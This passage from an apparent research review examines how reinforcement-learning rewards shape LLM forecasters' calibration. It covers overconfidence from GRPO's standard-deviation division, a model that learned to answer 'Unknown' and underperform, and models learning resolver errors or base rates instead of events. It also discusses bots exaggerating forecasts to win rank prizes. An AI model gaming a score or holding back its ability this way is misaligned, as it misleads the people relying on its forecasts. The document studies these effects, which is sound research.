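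The starting model, GLM-4.5-Air, had a Brier score of 0.731 on 230 later events, and training improved it to 0.626. This version of the score adds up the squared errors for all of a question's options, usually more than two, so it runs from 0 to 2 and can't be compared with the Brier scores above. Giving every option the same probability scored 0.771, so the starting model was only slightly better than that. After training, the model did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.624 with the same search tools.

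Training on several dates for each event accounts for part of the gain. When Ye and colleagues used only one date per event, the score was 0.668. The extra dates helped most on forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed, by 0.072, and least on those made in the last three days, by 0.017.

Such training can narrow both the information gap, which comes from evidence the model missed, and the reporting gap, which comes from misjudging the evidence it found. Suppose the articles a model found support a 60% chance, while the full archive would support 80% in half of such cases and 40% in the other half. The information gap is the average squared difference between the full-archive probabilities and 60%, which is 0.2² = 0.04. If the model reports 70% instead of 60%, it adds a reporting gap of 0.1² = 0.01. Together, the two gaps make its expected Brier score 0.05 worse than that of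 a perfect forecaster who has read the whole archive.

To find out which gap had shrunk, Ye and colleagues saved the articles found by the model before and after training. They then had models without search tools forecast from each set:

| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
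| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

Every model did better with the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016. The trained model had therefore learned to find articles that are useful to any forecaster. Training improved reporting about four times as much. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06.

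More than half of that advantage, 0.035, remained when neither model had any articles, so that part cannot come from reading evidence more skillfully. The model may have learned better starting estimates for the kinds of questions that appear on Polymarket, which supplied both the training and the test events.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also trained a model to search, using more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. Calibration improved by 30–40%, and searches per forecast fell from 3.8 to 2.25. They interpret the drop in searches as greater discipline, but fewer searches don't always come with better forecasts. When Ye and colleagues applied the OpenForecaster method to GLM-4.5-Air, the trained model used its tools about a third less often, and its Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765.

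### Why developers choose short horizons

The table compares the horizons of the training questions. Mantic and the 2025 Turtel paper give no figures, but the dates of Mantic's questions set an upper limit on their horizons.

| Study | Model trained | Training questions | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | 3,762 | 42 days on average from opening to resolution |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 110,000 | No figure; random date between opening and scheduled close |
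| Chandak and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen3-8B | About 54,000 | News ends at least a month before resolution |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | Days to several weeks |
| Mantic, in Thinking Machines, 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 | No figure; at most 17 months |
| Ye and colleagues, 2026 | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events | Median of 8 days |

The horizons are short partly because single outcomes are noisy, so a model needs a great many of them. Levy tested how much this noise interferes with learning on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one copy of a small model for getting close to the correct answer. For a second copy, Levy treated the answer as a percentage chance and drew a random outcome, so that an answer of 40 became a target of 100 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. A third copy received rewards only for putting its answer in the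 right format.

After 512 examples, the first copy answered about 75% of the problems correctly, the second about 65% and the third about 67.5%. By then, the model had learned nothing useful from random outcomes. The gap between the second and third copies is no larger than the usual variation between runs.

Levy saw a similar failure with real events. Models trained on the outcomes of Manifold and Metaculus questions ended up answering 50% to everything. Levy then trained models to predict Polymarket prices instead, and they learned quickly. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, came closer to the market's prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This test measured agreement with the market, not accuracy about what happened.

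These experiments overstate the difficulty of learning from outcomes. In a note added in October 2026, Levy writes that the training had kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which weakens the results for outcomes. The Turtel projects omitted the division and improved their models using outcomes alone. The LessWrong post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* describes switching from market prices to real outcomes, after which a trained DeepSeek V3.1 outperformed much larger commercial models on 100 questions from Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament. A model can learn from noisy outcomes, but it needs more resolved questions to do so.

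Short-resolving questions are the quickest way to collect a large number of outcomes. Chandak and colleagues consider even these too slow to resolve, so they write questions about events that have already happened. Asking about the same event on several dates, as AlphaBet does, adds training examples but not outcomes.

Waiting a few years would not remove the knowledge cutoff's limit on horizons, because developers want to train the newest models, and each new model has a later cutoff. A new model's training text may describe the events in questions that were suitable for its predecessor.

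Training on market prices avoids the wait for a distant event to resolve, because a market on that event already has a price. But a model trained to match prices also learns the market's mistakes, and it is not rewarded for correcting them.

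## Overconfidence and hedging learned from the reward

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster no reason to distort a probability in either direction. Models trained on such scores have still learned to be overconfident, giving more extreme probabilities than events justify. Researchers also suspect that some models hedge, reporting probabilities closer to 50% or to the base rate than the evidence warrants. These distortions could come from the way training uses the scores, the limited amount of training, tendencies the model already had, or a prize that depends on something other than the score.

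### How dividing by the spread rewards exaggeration

The best-understood cause is the step in the original GRPO that divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec work out what this does to a yes/no forecast. Write q for the true chance of yes, and r₁(p) and r₀(p) for the reward that a forecast p earns if the answer is yes or no. The group's average rewards in the two cases are r̄₁ and r̄₀, and their standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₀. Over many similar questions, the average advantage of p without the division is

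q(r₁(p) − r̄₁) + (1 − q)(r₀(p) − r̄₀)

With the division it is approximately

q(r₁(p) − r̄₁)/σ₁ + (1 − q)(r₀(p) − r̄₀)/σ₀

If σ₁ and σ₀ were equal, the division would only change the size of the update. When they differ, the model learns as though the chance of yes were not q but

q̃ = (q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀)

Suppose a model gives three forecasts, 60%, 70% and 80%, for a question whose true chance of resolving yes is 70%, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If the answer is yes, the rewards are −0.16, −0.09 and −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.049. If it is no, they are −0.36, −0.49 and −0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.114. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the penalty for a confident error by more than half relative to the gain from a confident success.

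| Forecast | Average advantage without division | With division, if yes | With division, if no | Average advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.003 | −1.29 | +1.19 | −0.54 |
| 70% | +0.007 | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.11 |
| 80% | −0.003 | +1.15 | −1.25 | +0.43 |

Training favors the correct forecast of 70% without the division, but favors 80% with it. With the division, the formula for q̃ gives a target of 84%. This target changes with the model's forecasts, reaching 92% once they have risen to 74%, 84% and 94%.

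A simple rule describes this drift. When a model's forecasts lie close together around some value p, σ₁ and σ₀ are roughly in proportion to 1 − p and p, under both the Brier score and the log score. In terms of odds, the chance of yes divided by the chance of no, this gives

target odds ≈ true odds × odds the model currently reports

If the true chance and the current forecast are both 70%, the product of their odds is 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4, which corresponds to 84%. Each step multiplies the forecast's odds by the true odds again, so forecasts keep moving toward 100% if the true chance is above one half and toward 0% if it is below. But a model that starts at 20% on the same questions is first trained toward 37%, well below the true chance, and overshoots only later.

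Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to questions with several options, where the division can sharpen the forecast, flatten it or move probability from one option to another. It sharpens the forecast if the more likely options have smaller reward spreads. Their proof assumes a large group of answers based on the same evidence, so it describes how training pushes a forecast at one moment and does not guarantee that an agent trained without the division will be calibrated.

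### The effect in trained models

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with a known chance of yes. A minimal model picked a probability between 1% and 99% for each category and received the log score as its reward. With the division, it learned to answer 1% for every category with a chance below one half and 99% for every category above it. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell in real laboratory experiments.

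The table compares their results with those of two forecasting projects. Calibration error is the average unsquared gap between the forecasts in a bin and how often the events happened. The Brier scores use the version for questions with several options, which ranges from 0 to 2.

| Experiment | Measure | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial questions | Calibration error | 0.239 | 0.002 |
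| Gene experiments | Calibration error | 0.292 | 0.036 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | Forecasts of 0–10% or 90–100% | 39.3% | 7.9% |
| Ye and colleagues, Brier reward | Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Ye and colleagues, log reward | Brier score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

In the gene experiments, the model was on the right side of 50% about as often with the division (67% of the time) as without it (68%), so a developer who checked only this measure would have missed the problem.

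Many of the extreme forecasts that Turtel and colleagues observed were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, the model reasoned that the chance was "almost zero" and answered 0.000. On another question, it gave a probability of 1 after adding the condition "unless I'm missing something". In the later run, which used more data and added penalties, the share of forecasts in the two extreme ranges rose from 7.9% to 13.1%. The rise could be due to either change or both.

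These shares do not measure overconfidence directly, because an extreme probability is the right answer to some questions. One test question was whether London's highest temperature on a particular day would be between 37 and 38°F, and a forecaster should usually give such a narrow range a low probability.

The ablation by Ye and colleagues is better evidence on real events, since the two runs in each pair differed only in the division. Training with the division left the model worse than it was before training, when it scored 0.731 on the same events. Some of the gap under the Brier reward came from unusable answers, which received the worst possible score. There were 121 of them among 3,188 forecasts with the division and 3 without. Under the log reward, the gap was just as large even though the two runs had similar numbers of unusable answers, 10 and 13. The option the model rated most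 likely was right about as often with the division as without it, but the division made the model's probabilities too extreme.

### Proper scores that pull with different strength

Leaving out the division restores the right target, but a model with limited training may not reach it. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* compares five proper scores as rewards for training gpt-oss-120b, all without the division. The training set had 7,076 yes/no questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days, and the test set had 965 others, of which 28.5% resolved yes. Answering 28.5% to every test question would have given a Brier score of 0.204.

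| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The discrimination column gives the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't happen. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast probability. The two beta scores work like the Brier score, but Beta(2,8) gives more weight to errors at low probabilities and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%.

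Beta(8,8) is a proper scoring rule like the others, but training with it left calibration almost as poor as before. It penalizes a small misstatement nearly 1,300 times less when the true chance is 10% than when it is 50%, so it gave the model almost no incentive to get low probabilities right. This mattered because most of these questions resolved no. Too little reasoning is an unlikely explanation, because this model wrote the longest answers.

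The Brier score has a milder form of the same weakness. When an event has a 3% chance, answering 0% instead of 3% worsens the expected score by only 0.0009. The log score penalizes that answer far more heavily, which is consistent with the log-trained model's lower calibration error. But the differences among the best four rewards are small, and only one model was trained with each reward in the main comparison.

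The method of bounding the log score also matters. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* treats any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%. The honest forecast still has the best expected score within the permitted range, but a forecast of 0% scores the same as one of 0.1%. Ye and colleagues instead put a floor only under the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecast of 0% then earns a perfect score if the event doesn't happen and the same bounded penalty as 0.1% if it does. They prove that 0% can therefore have a better expected score than the true probability. With a floor of 0.1%, this rewards overconfidence only on events less likely than about 0.27%, for which 0% is the best forecast.

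Limits on the final forecast cause hedging instead, regardless of what the model has learned. BLF, a forecasting system that Ye and colleagues used for comparison, restricts its yes/no forecasts to between 5% and 95%. If an event has a 1% chance, BLF has to report at least 5%. Reporting 5% instead of 1% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0016, but the expected log score by about 0.025.

### Honest uncertainty and hedging

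A forecast near the base rate is a hedge only if the model could have made a better one from the information it had. A model that cannot distinguish likely events from unlikely ones does best by giving them all the base rate, and that forecast accurately reflects its uncertainty.

In the earlier example of 100 questions, a capable model can pick out 20 as likely. Of those 20, 14 resolve yes, compared with 6 of the other 80.

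| Model | Forecast on the 20 likely questions | Forecast on the other 80 | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot sort, honest | 20% | 20% | Yes | 0.160 |
| Can sort, honest | 70% | 7.5% | Yes | 0.098 |
| Can sort, hedges halfway | 45% | 13.75% | No | 0.113 |
| Can sort, hedges completely | 20% | 20% | Yes | 0.160 |

A calibration check can detect partial hedging, because events forecast at 45% happen 70% of the time, but it can't detect complete hedging. The first and last models give identical forecasts, so no score computed from those forecasts can distinguish them. A researcher needs other evidence of what the model can predict, such as its forecasts before training or under a different reward.

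Xu and colleagues write that rewards based only on outcomes may, in some training setups, encourage a model to answer with base rates. This common warning is hard to assess. A model might give base rates because it has learned to hide what it knows, or because it has not yet learned to use the evidence.

Slow learning is plausible because a little skill improves the Brier score only slightly. If the base rate is 30% and the evidence supports 35%, moving the forecast from 30% to 35% improves the expected score by only 0.05², or 0.0025. Distinguishing a ten-point improvement from luck takes hundreds of questions, and a five-point improvement takes about four times as many. A short training run could therefore end with the model still near the base rate, even though moving away from it would improve the expected reward. This explanation rests on arithmetic, and if it is right, more training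 would fix the problem.

### Why a Brier reward taught a model to answer "Unknown"

Chandak and colleagues found something close to learned hedging when they trained OpenForecaster on questions that ask for a name or a place. If p is the probability that the model gives its answer, the adapted Brier score is

score = 1 − (1 − p)² if the answer is right, −p² if it is wrong

If the answer has a probability q of being right and the model reports a probability p, the expected score is 2pq − p². This is highest when p = q, so the score is proper in this respect, and an honest report earns q² on average.

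Squaring leaves almost no reward for a good guess on a hard question. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, while answering "Unknown" with a probability of 0% earns 0. Raising the chance of being right on an easier question from 60% to 70% adds 0.13. Training therefore does little to reinforce the occasional correct guess on a hard question, or the search for one.

The remedy was to add 1 point for every correct answer. An honest guess with probability q of being correct then has an expected reward of q + q², so the 10% guess earns 0.11 on average instead of 0.01. Because the bonus doesn't depend on the stated probability, reporting the true chance still maximizes the expected reward.

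Chandak and colleagues trained the same model with three rewards and compared the results on 207 questions written from *Guardian* articles of July 2025:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | Adapted Brier score below 0, worse than stating 0% confidence every time |
| Adapted Brier score only | "Unknown" in about 40% of answers, with confidence near 0 |
| Both added together | "Unknown" in about 4% of answers; highest accuracy, with a Brier score at least as good |

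The overconfidence in the first result has an obvious cause, since a reward for correctness alone gives the model no reason to state its confidence truthfully. The second result is less straightforward. A 0% chance that "Unknown" is the right name is accurate, but the model had stopped looking for better answers. In the third run, the same starting model, trained on the same questions, made more guesses and got more of them right, which shows that the model in the second run had been performing below its ability.

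Chandak and colleagues also give the example of a model asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025. The answer was India. Before training, the model said South Korea with 85% confidence, largely because of an article about tariffs on Samsung phones. Midway through training it still said South Korea, but with 60% confidence, and later it said China with 30%. This looks more like an improvement in calibration than a model that "learns to hedge", as the paper describes it, because the evidence never justified 85% confidence.

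In another example, the model reasoned that under the scoring rule a higher probability would score better if its answer was right and a lower one would score better if it was wrong, and concluded that it should be honest about its confidence. This shows that the model could reason about the score, but not that it was shading its forecasts. Later in training, it considered 40% and 50% for an answer before settling on 60%, and the answer was wrong.

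### Habits from before training and from combining forecasts

Some models hedged before anyone rewarded them for forecasting. The 2024 system built by Halawi and colleagues rarely gave low probabilities. On validation questions where the human crowd was unsure, it beat the crowd with a Brier score of 0.199 against 0.246, but it lost where the crowd was nearly certain. Events it gave probabilities near 0 happened less often than it predicted, and events it gave probabilities near 1 happened more often. Its forecasts also improved more slowly than the crowd's as the resolution date approached and the evidence became more decisive.

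Halawi and colleagues suggest that the hedging came from safety training, which teaches models to be cautious in what they tell users. They did not test this by comparing models with and without such training. Their system combined six forecasts into a trimmed mean, which discounts the most extreme ones, and this could also have kept its forecasts away from 0 and 1. GPT-4 was the strongest model they used, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

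*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* compared five rewards and found that the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one and were better calibrated. Training on a proper score reduced the untrained model's tendency to forecast too high. Prompts can also shape such tendencies. Ye and colleagues told AlphaBet that it would lose points for both overconfidence and "reflexive hedging", and forbade probabilities of 0 or 1 unless an outcome was truly impossible or certain.

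Many systems sample several answers to a question and report the median, as Turtel and colleagues did. Outliers affect the median less than the mean. If the samples are 5%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 90%, the median is 10% while the mean is 25%. But the median can also be underconfident. Suppose the starting odds are even and two answers rely on independent clues that each support 70%. Together the clues support 84%, yet the median is still 70%. This underconfidence is smaller when the samples draw on the same articles and mostly repeat the same evidence.

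Calibrated single answers can produce an underconfident forecast when combined by taking their median. Training does not correct this, because it rewards each answer separately and never scores the median. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* pools all five sampled answers in its main results, so its calibration figures describe the single answers that training rewarded, not their median.

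### Prizes for rank

A contest can reward distorted forecasts even if it uses a proper score, because the forecasts most likely to win may not be the ones with the best expected score. Suppose ten equally well-informed bots forecast 50 independent events that each have a 70% chance of happening, and the bot with the best Brier score wins the whole prize. If all ten report 70%, they tie, and each can expect a tenth of the prize.

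If one of them reports 80% every time, its expected Brier score gets worse by 0.01 per question, but it beats the other nine whenever at least 38 of the events happen. The chance of that is 22%, so exaggerating more than doubles its expected winnings. Reporting 60% would work about as well, because it would win when unusually few events happen. Reporting 100% would win less than 1% of the time. A prize for first place therefore rewards forecasts that differ from the others, and moderate overconfidence is one way to produce them.

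Luck matters less in contests with more questions. With 297 questions, as in FutureEval's spring 2026 season, reporting 80% would win only about 3% of the time, and only a smaller exaggeration would help. The contests most likely to reward exaggeration are therefore Metaculus' two-week tournaments and the Metaculus Cup, which are about as short as the one in the example. A high place in the Cup brings a bot attention even without prize money. Concentrating FutureEval's $50,000 on the top places would also create an incentive to exaggerate, whereas paying each bot maker a fixed amount per point would not. On a leaderboard such as ForecastBench's, an entrant with several submissions can make some bolder than others and publicize whichever does best.

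Comparisons between teams are less vulnerable to exaggerated forecasts, because the median that FutureEval uses for its bot team limits the influence of any single bold bot. GRPO compares answers with one another during training, but without the division by the standard deviation, each answer's advantage depends on how far its score is from the group's average, not just on its rank. A developer could bring the problem back by choosing among trained models by their rank in a short tournament. The published rankings do not show whether bot makers exaggerate to improve their rank, so this concern is based only on their incentives.

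### How strong the evidence for learned hedging is

The experiments showed that GRPO's division made models overconfident and that removing it greatly reduced the overconfidence. Among the forms of hedging, only "Unknown" answers were tested in a comparable experiment. Changing the reward nearly eliminated them, but they arose on questions that require a model to come up with a name, and yes/no questions don't allow that answer.

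On yes/no questions, the most striking shift toward 50% was in Levy's experiments, where models trained on real outcomes ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy had kept the division, but it probably didn't cause this, because it pushes forecasts away from 50%. The models may simply have failed to learn from noisy outcomes. By contrast, the models in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* moved toward lower probabilities and became better calibrated, instead of learning to hedge toward 50%.

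The evidence that proper-score training teaches models to hedge on yes/no questions is therefore weak. Good calibration doesn't rule out hedging, since a model that always forecasts the base rate is also calibrated. A more direct test would give a second model the trained model's written reasoning, without its probability, and ask for a forecast. If the second model separated the events that happened from those that didn't better than the trained model had, using only that reasoning, then the reasoning would contain information missing from the trained model's forecasts.

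## Ambiguous resolution criteria and other shortcuts to a good score

A scoring rule compares a forecast with the recorded resolution, which does not always match what happened. If a resolver makes predictable mistakes, a model scores better by predicting them. A model can also score well by assuming that most questions resolve no, by finding the outcome in its search results, or by copying a market price. Scores gained in these ways don't reliably show how useful the model's forecasts will be.

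### Forecasting a fallible resolver

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. If it happens, the resolver recognizes it only 70% of the time, perhaps because such events get little press coverage. If it doesn't happen, the resolver still says yes 5% of the time. The chance of a yes resolution is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.42 + 0.02 = 0.44

The best-scoring forecast under any proper scoring rule is therefore 44%. Reporting the event's true chance of 60% instead worsens the expected Brier score by 0.16², or about 0.026. Training improved the score by roughly that much in Turtel and colleagues' 2025 experiments.

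In general, if q is the chance of the event, s the share of real events that the resolver recognizes and f the share of non-events it wrongly resolves yes, then

chance of a yes resolution = f + (s − f)q

With this resolver, the forecast that scores best is 70% for an event that is certain to happen and 5% for an impossible one. A calibration check cannot reveal the problem, because it uses the same resolutions. Questions about events with a 60% chance of happening resolve yes 44% of the time, so a forecast of 44% looks calibrated and an honest forecast of 60% looks overconfident. A user who knew both of the resolver's error rates could work back from 44% to 60%, but users rarely know them.

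Resolution errors that are equally likely in both directions also distort forecasts, because they give forecasters a reason to hedge even when the scoring rule is proper. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) considers a resolver that reverses the correct answer with a fixed probability. If it reverses 2% of answers, an event with a 0.1% chance resolves yes about 2.1% of the time. Reporting 0.1% instead of 2.1% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0004, but the expected log score by about 0.044. Paleka and colleagues show that if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster facing this resolver improves its expected log score by never going below about 4% or above 96%.

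### The dispute over Zelenskyy's suit

On 22 May 2025, Polymarket opened a market on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. According to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, the criteria required a photograph or video of Zelenskyy "wearing a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025." On 24 June, he wore a dark jacket and trousers, apparently of the same fabric, to a NATO event. Some traders called this a suit, while others, according to *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026), objected that it lacked traditional elements such as a tie.

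Polymarket leaves such decisions to UMA, a system run on a blockchain. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and the answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set period. If someone does, holders of UMA's crypto token vote, and those who have staked more tokens have more voting power. In this case the first proposed answer was yes, but it was challenged and the token holders voted no. Traders had bet more than $200 million on the question. Many of them accused large token holders of manipulation, which UMA's co-founder denied.

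The ruling was fairly predictable to anyone who knew UMA's record. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* notes that UMA had already decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. Polymarket Guide's unsigned *Market Resolution and Response* reports that yes shares never traded above 20 cents in the final period and that 93% of the vote went to no. A forecaster who was sure that most people would call the outfit a suit could still have been right to forecast less than 20%.

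Resolvers also err in the other direction. In March 2025, a $7 million market on a Ukraine-US mineral deal resolved yes although the countries had no official agreement, according to Tim Craig of DL News. Sometimes no available answer fits. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) gives the example of a chess championship that ended with two declared winners when the market allowed only one.

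Few proposed answers are openly disputed. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructed Polymarket's records and counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1%. This is not an error rate, since some challenged answers are correct and some wrong ones go unchallenged. The paper also found 1,549 clarifications of the rules by question creators. Most came after the question had entered the resolution system but before anyone had proposed an answer, so early forecasters may have worked from rules that were less clear or read differently.

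Language models can predict UMA's rulings quite well once a dispute is under way. Wen and colleagues gave five models web access and 259 disputed markets, and the best, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with the final ruling in 89.6% of cases. They told the models to use only information from before the ruling, but searches could still have returned later pages, so the figure may be too high. The models were much worse at recognizing from the rules alone which markets would be disputed. On a set of markets of which half had been disputed, the most accurate model was right 57% of the time.

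### When knowing the resolver is a skill

To understand a question, a forecaster has to learn some conventions, such as what the question writer means by a term, which source decides the answer and whether an announcement counts as an action. Knowing these is a legitimate part of forecasting. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked a model whether "MATS applications" would open in March. Without news articles, the model correctly interpreted MATS as an academic program and answered yes. With them, it interpreted MATS as the Mid-America Trucking Show and answered no.

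Whether predicting the resolver's mistakes is also legitimate depends on what the user wants to know. A trader whose payout depends on the resolution should want the 44% in the earlier example, but a company preparing for the event itself needs the 60%, and a forecast of 44% would understate its risk by 16 percentage points. The model could report both numbers, but outcome-based training rewards only the forecast of the resolution. To check the forecast of the event itself, developers would need people to establish carefully what happened on at least a sample of questions.

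The training studies discussed so far do not document a forecaster exploiting ambiguous wording, so the concern rests on the incentive to do so. Wen and colleagues' models were poor at spotting future disputes, which suggests that exploiting ambiguity is not easy. But those models were not trained for the task, and a model trained on thousands of resolutions by one resolver has many chances to learn that resolver's habits. Researchers could test for this by asking a model, before and after training, for both the chance that an event happens and the chance that the question resolves yes. If training made the second forecast more accurate and the first less accurate, the model would have learned to predict the resolver's decisions instead of the event.

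### Errors in automated questions

Language models now write and resolve many training questions. Bosse and colleagues started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. A model with web access turned each into one to seven rough questions, and another model added precise resolution criteria. Models without web access wrote plausible questions about things that could no longer happen, such as a 2025 launch for a space mission already postponed to 2026.

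Other models then rated all 14,073 questions. Bosse and colleagues kept only those that received the top rating for both quality and clarity, and that a model judged another model could "very certainly" resolve. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about 11% of the original set. Expert forecasters reviewed 149 questions and accepted 75%. They considered 17% trivial or uninteresting and 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

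The resolver made four mistakes in the 100 resolutions that an expert checked. It gave two wrong yes/no answers, one in each direction, and twice failed to annul a question. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the resolver is wrong 4.9% of the time, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that 3.9% of the questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus historically. Two wrong yes/no answers are too few to show whether such errors lean toward yes or no.

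One error they describe does have a clear direction. The question was whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. Answering it required searching a database. Copies of Gemini 3 Pro found no reports of such additions and wrongly treated this as evidence that there had been none. If a resolver does this regularly, it is like the one that recognizes only 70% of events, and a model trained on its decisions will learn to give low probabilities to events that get little press.

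Using different models as resolvers helps more than using several copies of the same one, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. All five annulments came from Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which decided the cases where the Gemini 3 Pro copies disagreed. Gemini alone would have annulled none. On a question about whether a government website had listed certain grants by a deadline, Gemini checked only the current page, while Opus in some runs looked up archived versions from the right period.

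### What happens when hard questions are discarded

*Future-as-Label* used a single frozen model as its resolver and discarded questions that this model could not resolve with high confidence. Turtel and colleagues write that the remaining errors are only noise, because the resolver never sees the forecasts. Hiding the forecasts prevents a model from influencing its own resolutions, but the model can still learn the resolver's systematic errors. The resolver in the 44% example never sees the forecasts either, yet its errors can be learned because they depend on something visible in the question, such as how obscure the event is.

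Discarding questions after looking for the answer can also change how often the rest resolve yes. Suppose 100 obscure events each have a 30% chance of happening. The resolver can confirm 90% of those that happen, because some report exists, but only about half of those that don't, because it is hard to prove that nothing happened. That leaves 27 yes questions and 35 no questions. Events with a 30% chance now resolve yes 44% of the time in the training set, so the model learns to overestimate them, even though every resolution is correct.

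Bosse and colleagues avoid this problem by judging, as they write a question and before anyone knows the outcome, whether it can be resolved. Their filter still favors events with an official announcement or a published figure, so a model gets less practice with developments that are hard to define, such as whether an alliance is weakening. Developers who discard questions after writing them could have people resolve a random sample of the rejects and compare how often those and the kept questions resolve yes.

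### Most questions resolve no

About 29% of the questions Bosse and colleagues generated resolved yes. Many asked whether an institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months, and institutions usually take longer. The five forecasting setups they tested gave average probabilities between 37% and 42%. Lowering all of a setup's forecasts by its average excess over 29% would improve its Brier score by the square of that excess, or between 0.006 and 0.016. GPT-5 led GPT-5 Mini by 0.006, so a model could gain as much from this uniform adjustment as from a switch to a larger model, without learning anything about any particular event.

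The same effect inflates Mantic's scores. In the Thinking Machines post, a constant forecast of 18.8% earned 22.3 points, nearly half the trained model's score. Training raised the model's lead over that constant forecast from 16.3 to 23.5 points, so the improvement is still substantial.

A tendency to say no can make a model look like a better forecaster than people. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) compared Google's PaLM 2 with an internal prediction market for Google employees on 78 events, about a quarter of which happened.

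| Brier score | Employees' market | PaLM 2, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All events | 0.133 | 0.122 |
| Events that happened | 0.259 | 0.341 |
| Events that did not happen | 0.090 | 0.050 |
| Average of the last two rows | 0.175 | 0.196 |

PaLM 2 beat the market overall only because it did better on events that did not happen, which were the majority. Pratt and colleagues then reworded each question to ask about the opposite outcome. The average probabilities for an event and for its opposite should add up to 100%, but PaLM 2's added up to about 86%. It gave low probabilities to whatever the question described. PaLM 2 is an old model, and the models Bosse and colleagues tested leaned toward yes, so this result is not evidence of a general tendency in current models. The rewording test is still a useful check on a model trained mostly on questions that resolve no.

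The score in the table's last row gives the same total weight to events that happened and events that didn't, however common each is. It can expose a bias toward no, but it would make a bad training reward because it is not a proper scoring rule. If a quarter of events happen, a forecaster who believes an event has a 25% chance gets the best expected score by reporting 50%.

Base rates from training questions are legitimate evidence when a model's future questions resemble them, but they mislead when someone selects questions differently. For example, a risk officer who asks only about threats that already look serious may be asking about events that happen half the time. A model that has learned to subtract ten points from its forecasts would then do worse on those questions.

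Questions written from news articles can have the opposite bias, because newspapers report what happened. Paleka and colleagues cite one about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked something so specific in advance, so the detail suggests that the answer is yes. They trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from the dataset this one came from, without giving it any news. It answered over 80% of the yes/no questions correctly, although always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. On questions from Metaculus, which people write in advance, it scored only 55%.

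This kind of small model is useful for checking new training questions, because any success it has must come from the wording or from general patterns. Another defense is to write, for each original question, a similar one with the opposite answer. Paleka and colleagues consider this defense incomplete, since the questions can still be oddly specific.

### Answers that leak from the future

Researchers who test a model on past events usually restrict its searches to pages dated before the forecast. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tested how well this works in *ForecastGym*. They ran searches while prediction-market questions were still open and saved the results. After 60 of the questions had resolved, they repeated the searches with each search service's date filter on. They then had Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast from both sets of results.

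| Search results | Questions with the outcome all but stated | Gemini's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved before resolution | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, date filter | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, date filter | 92% | 0.080 |

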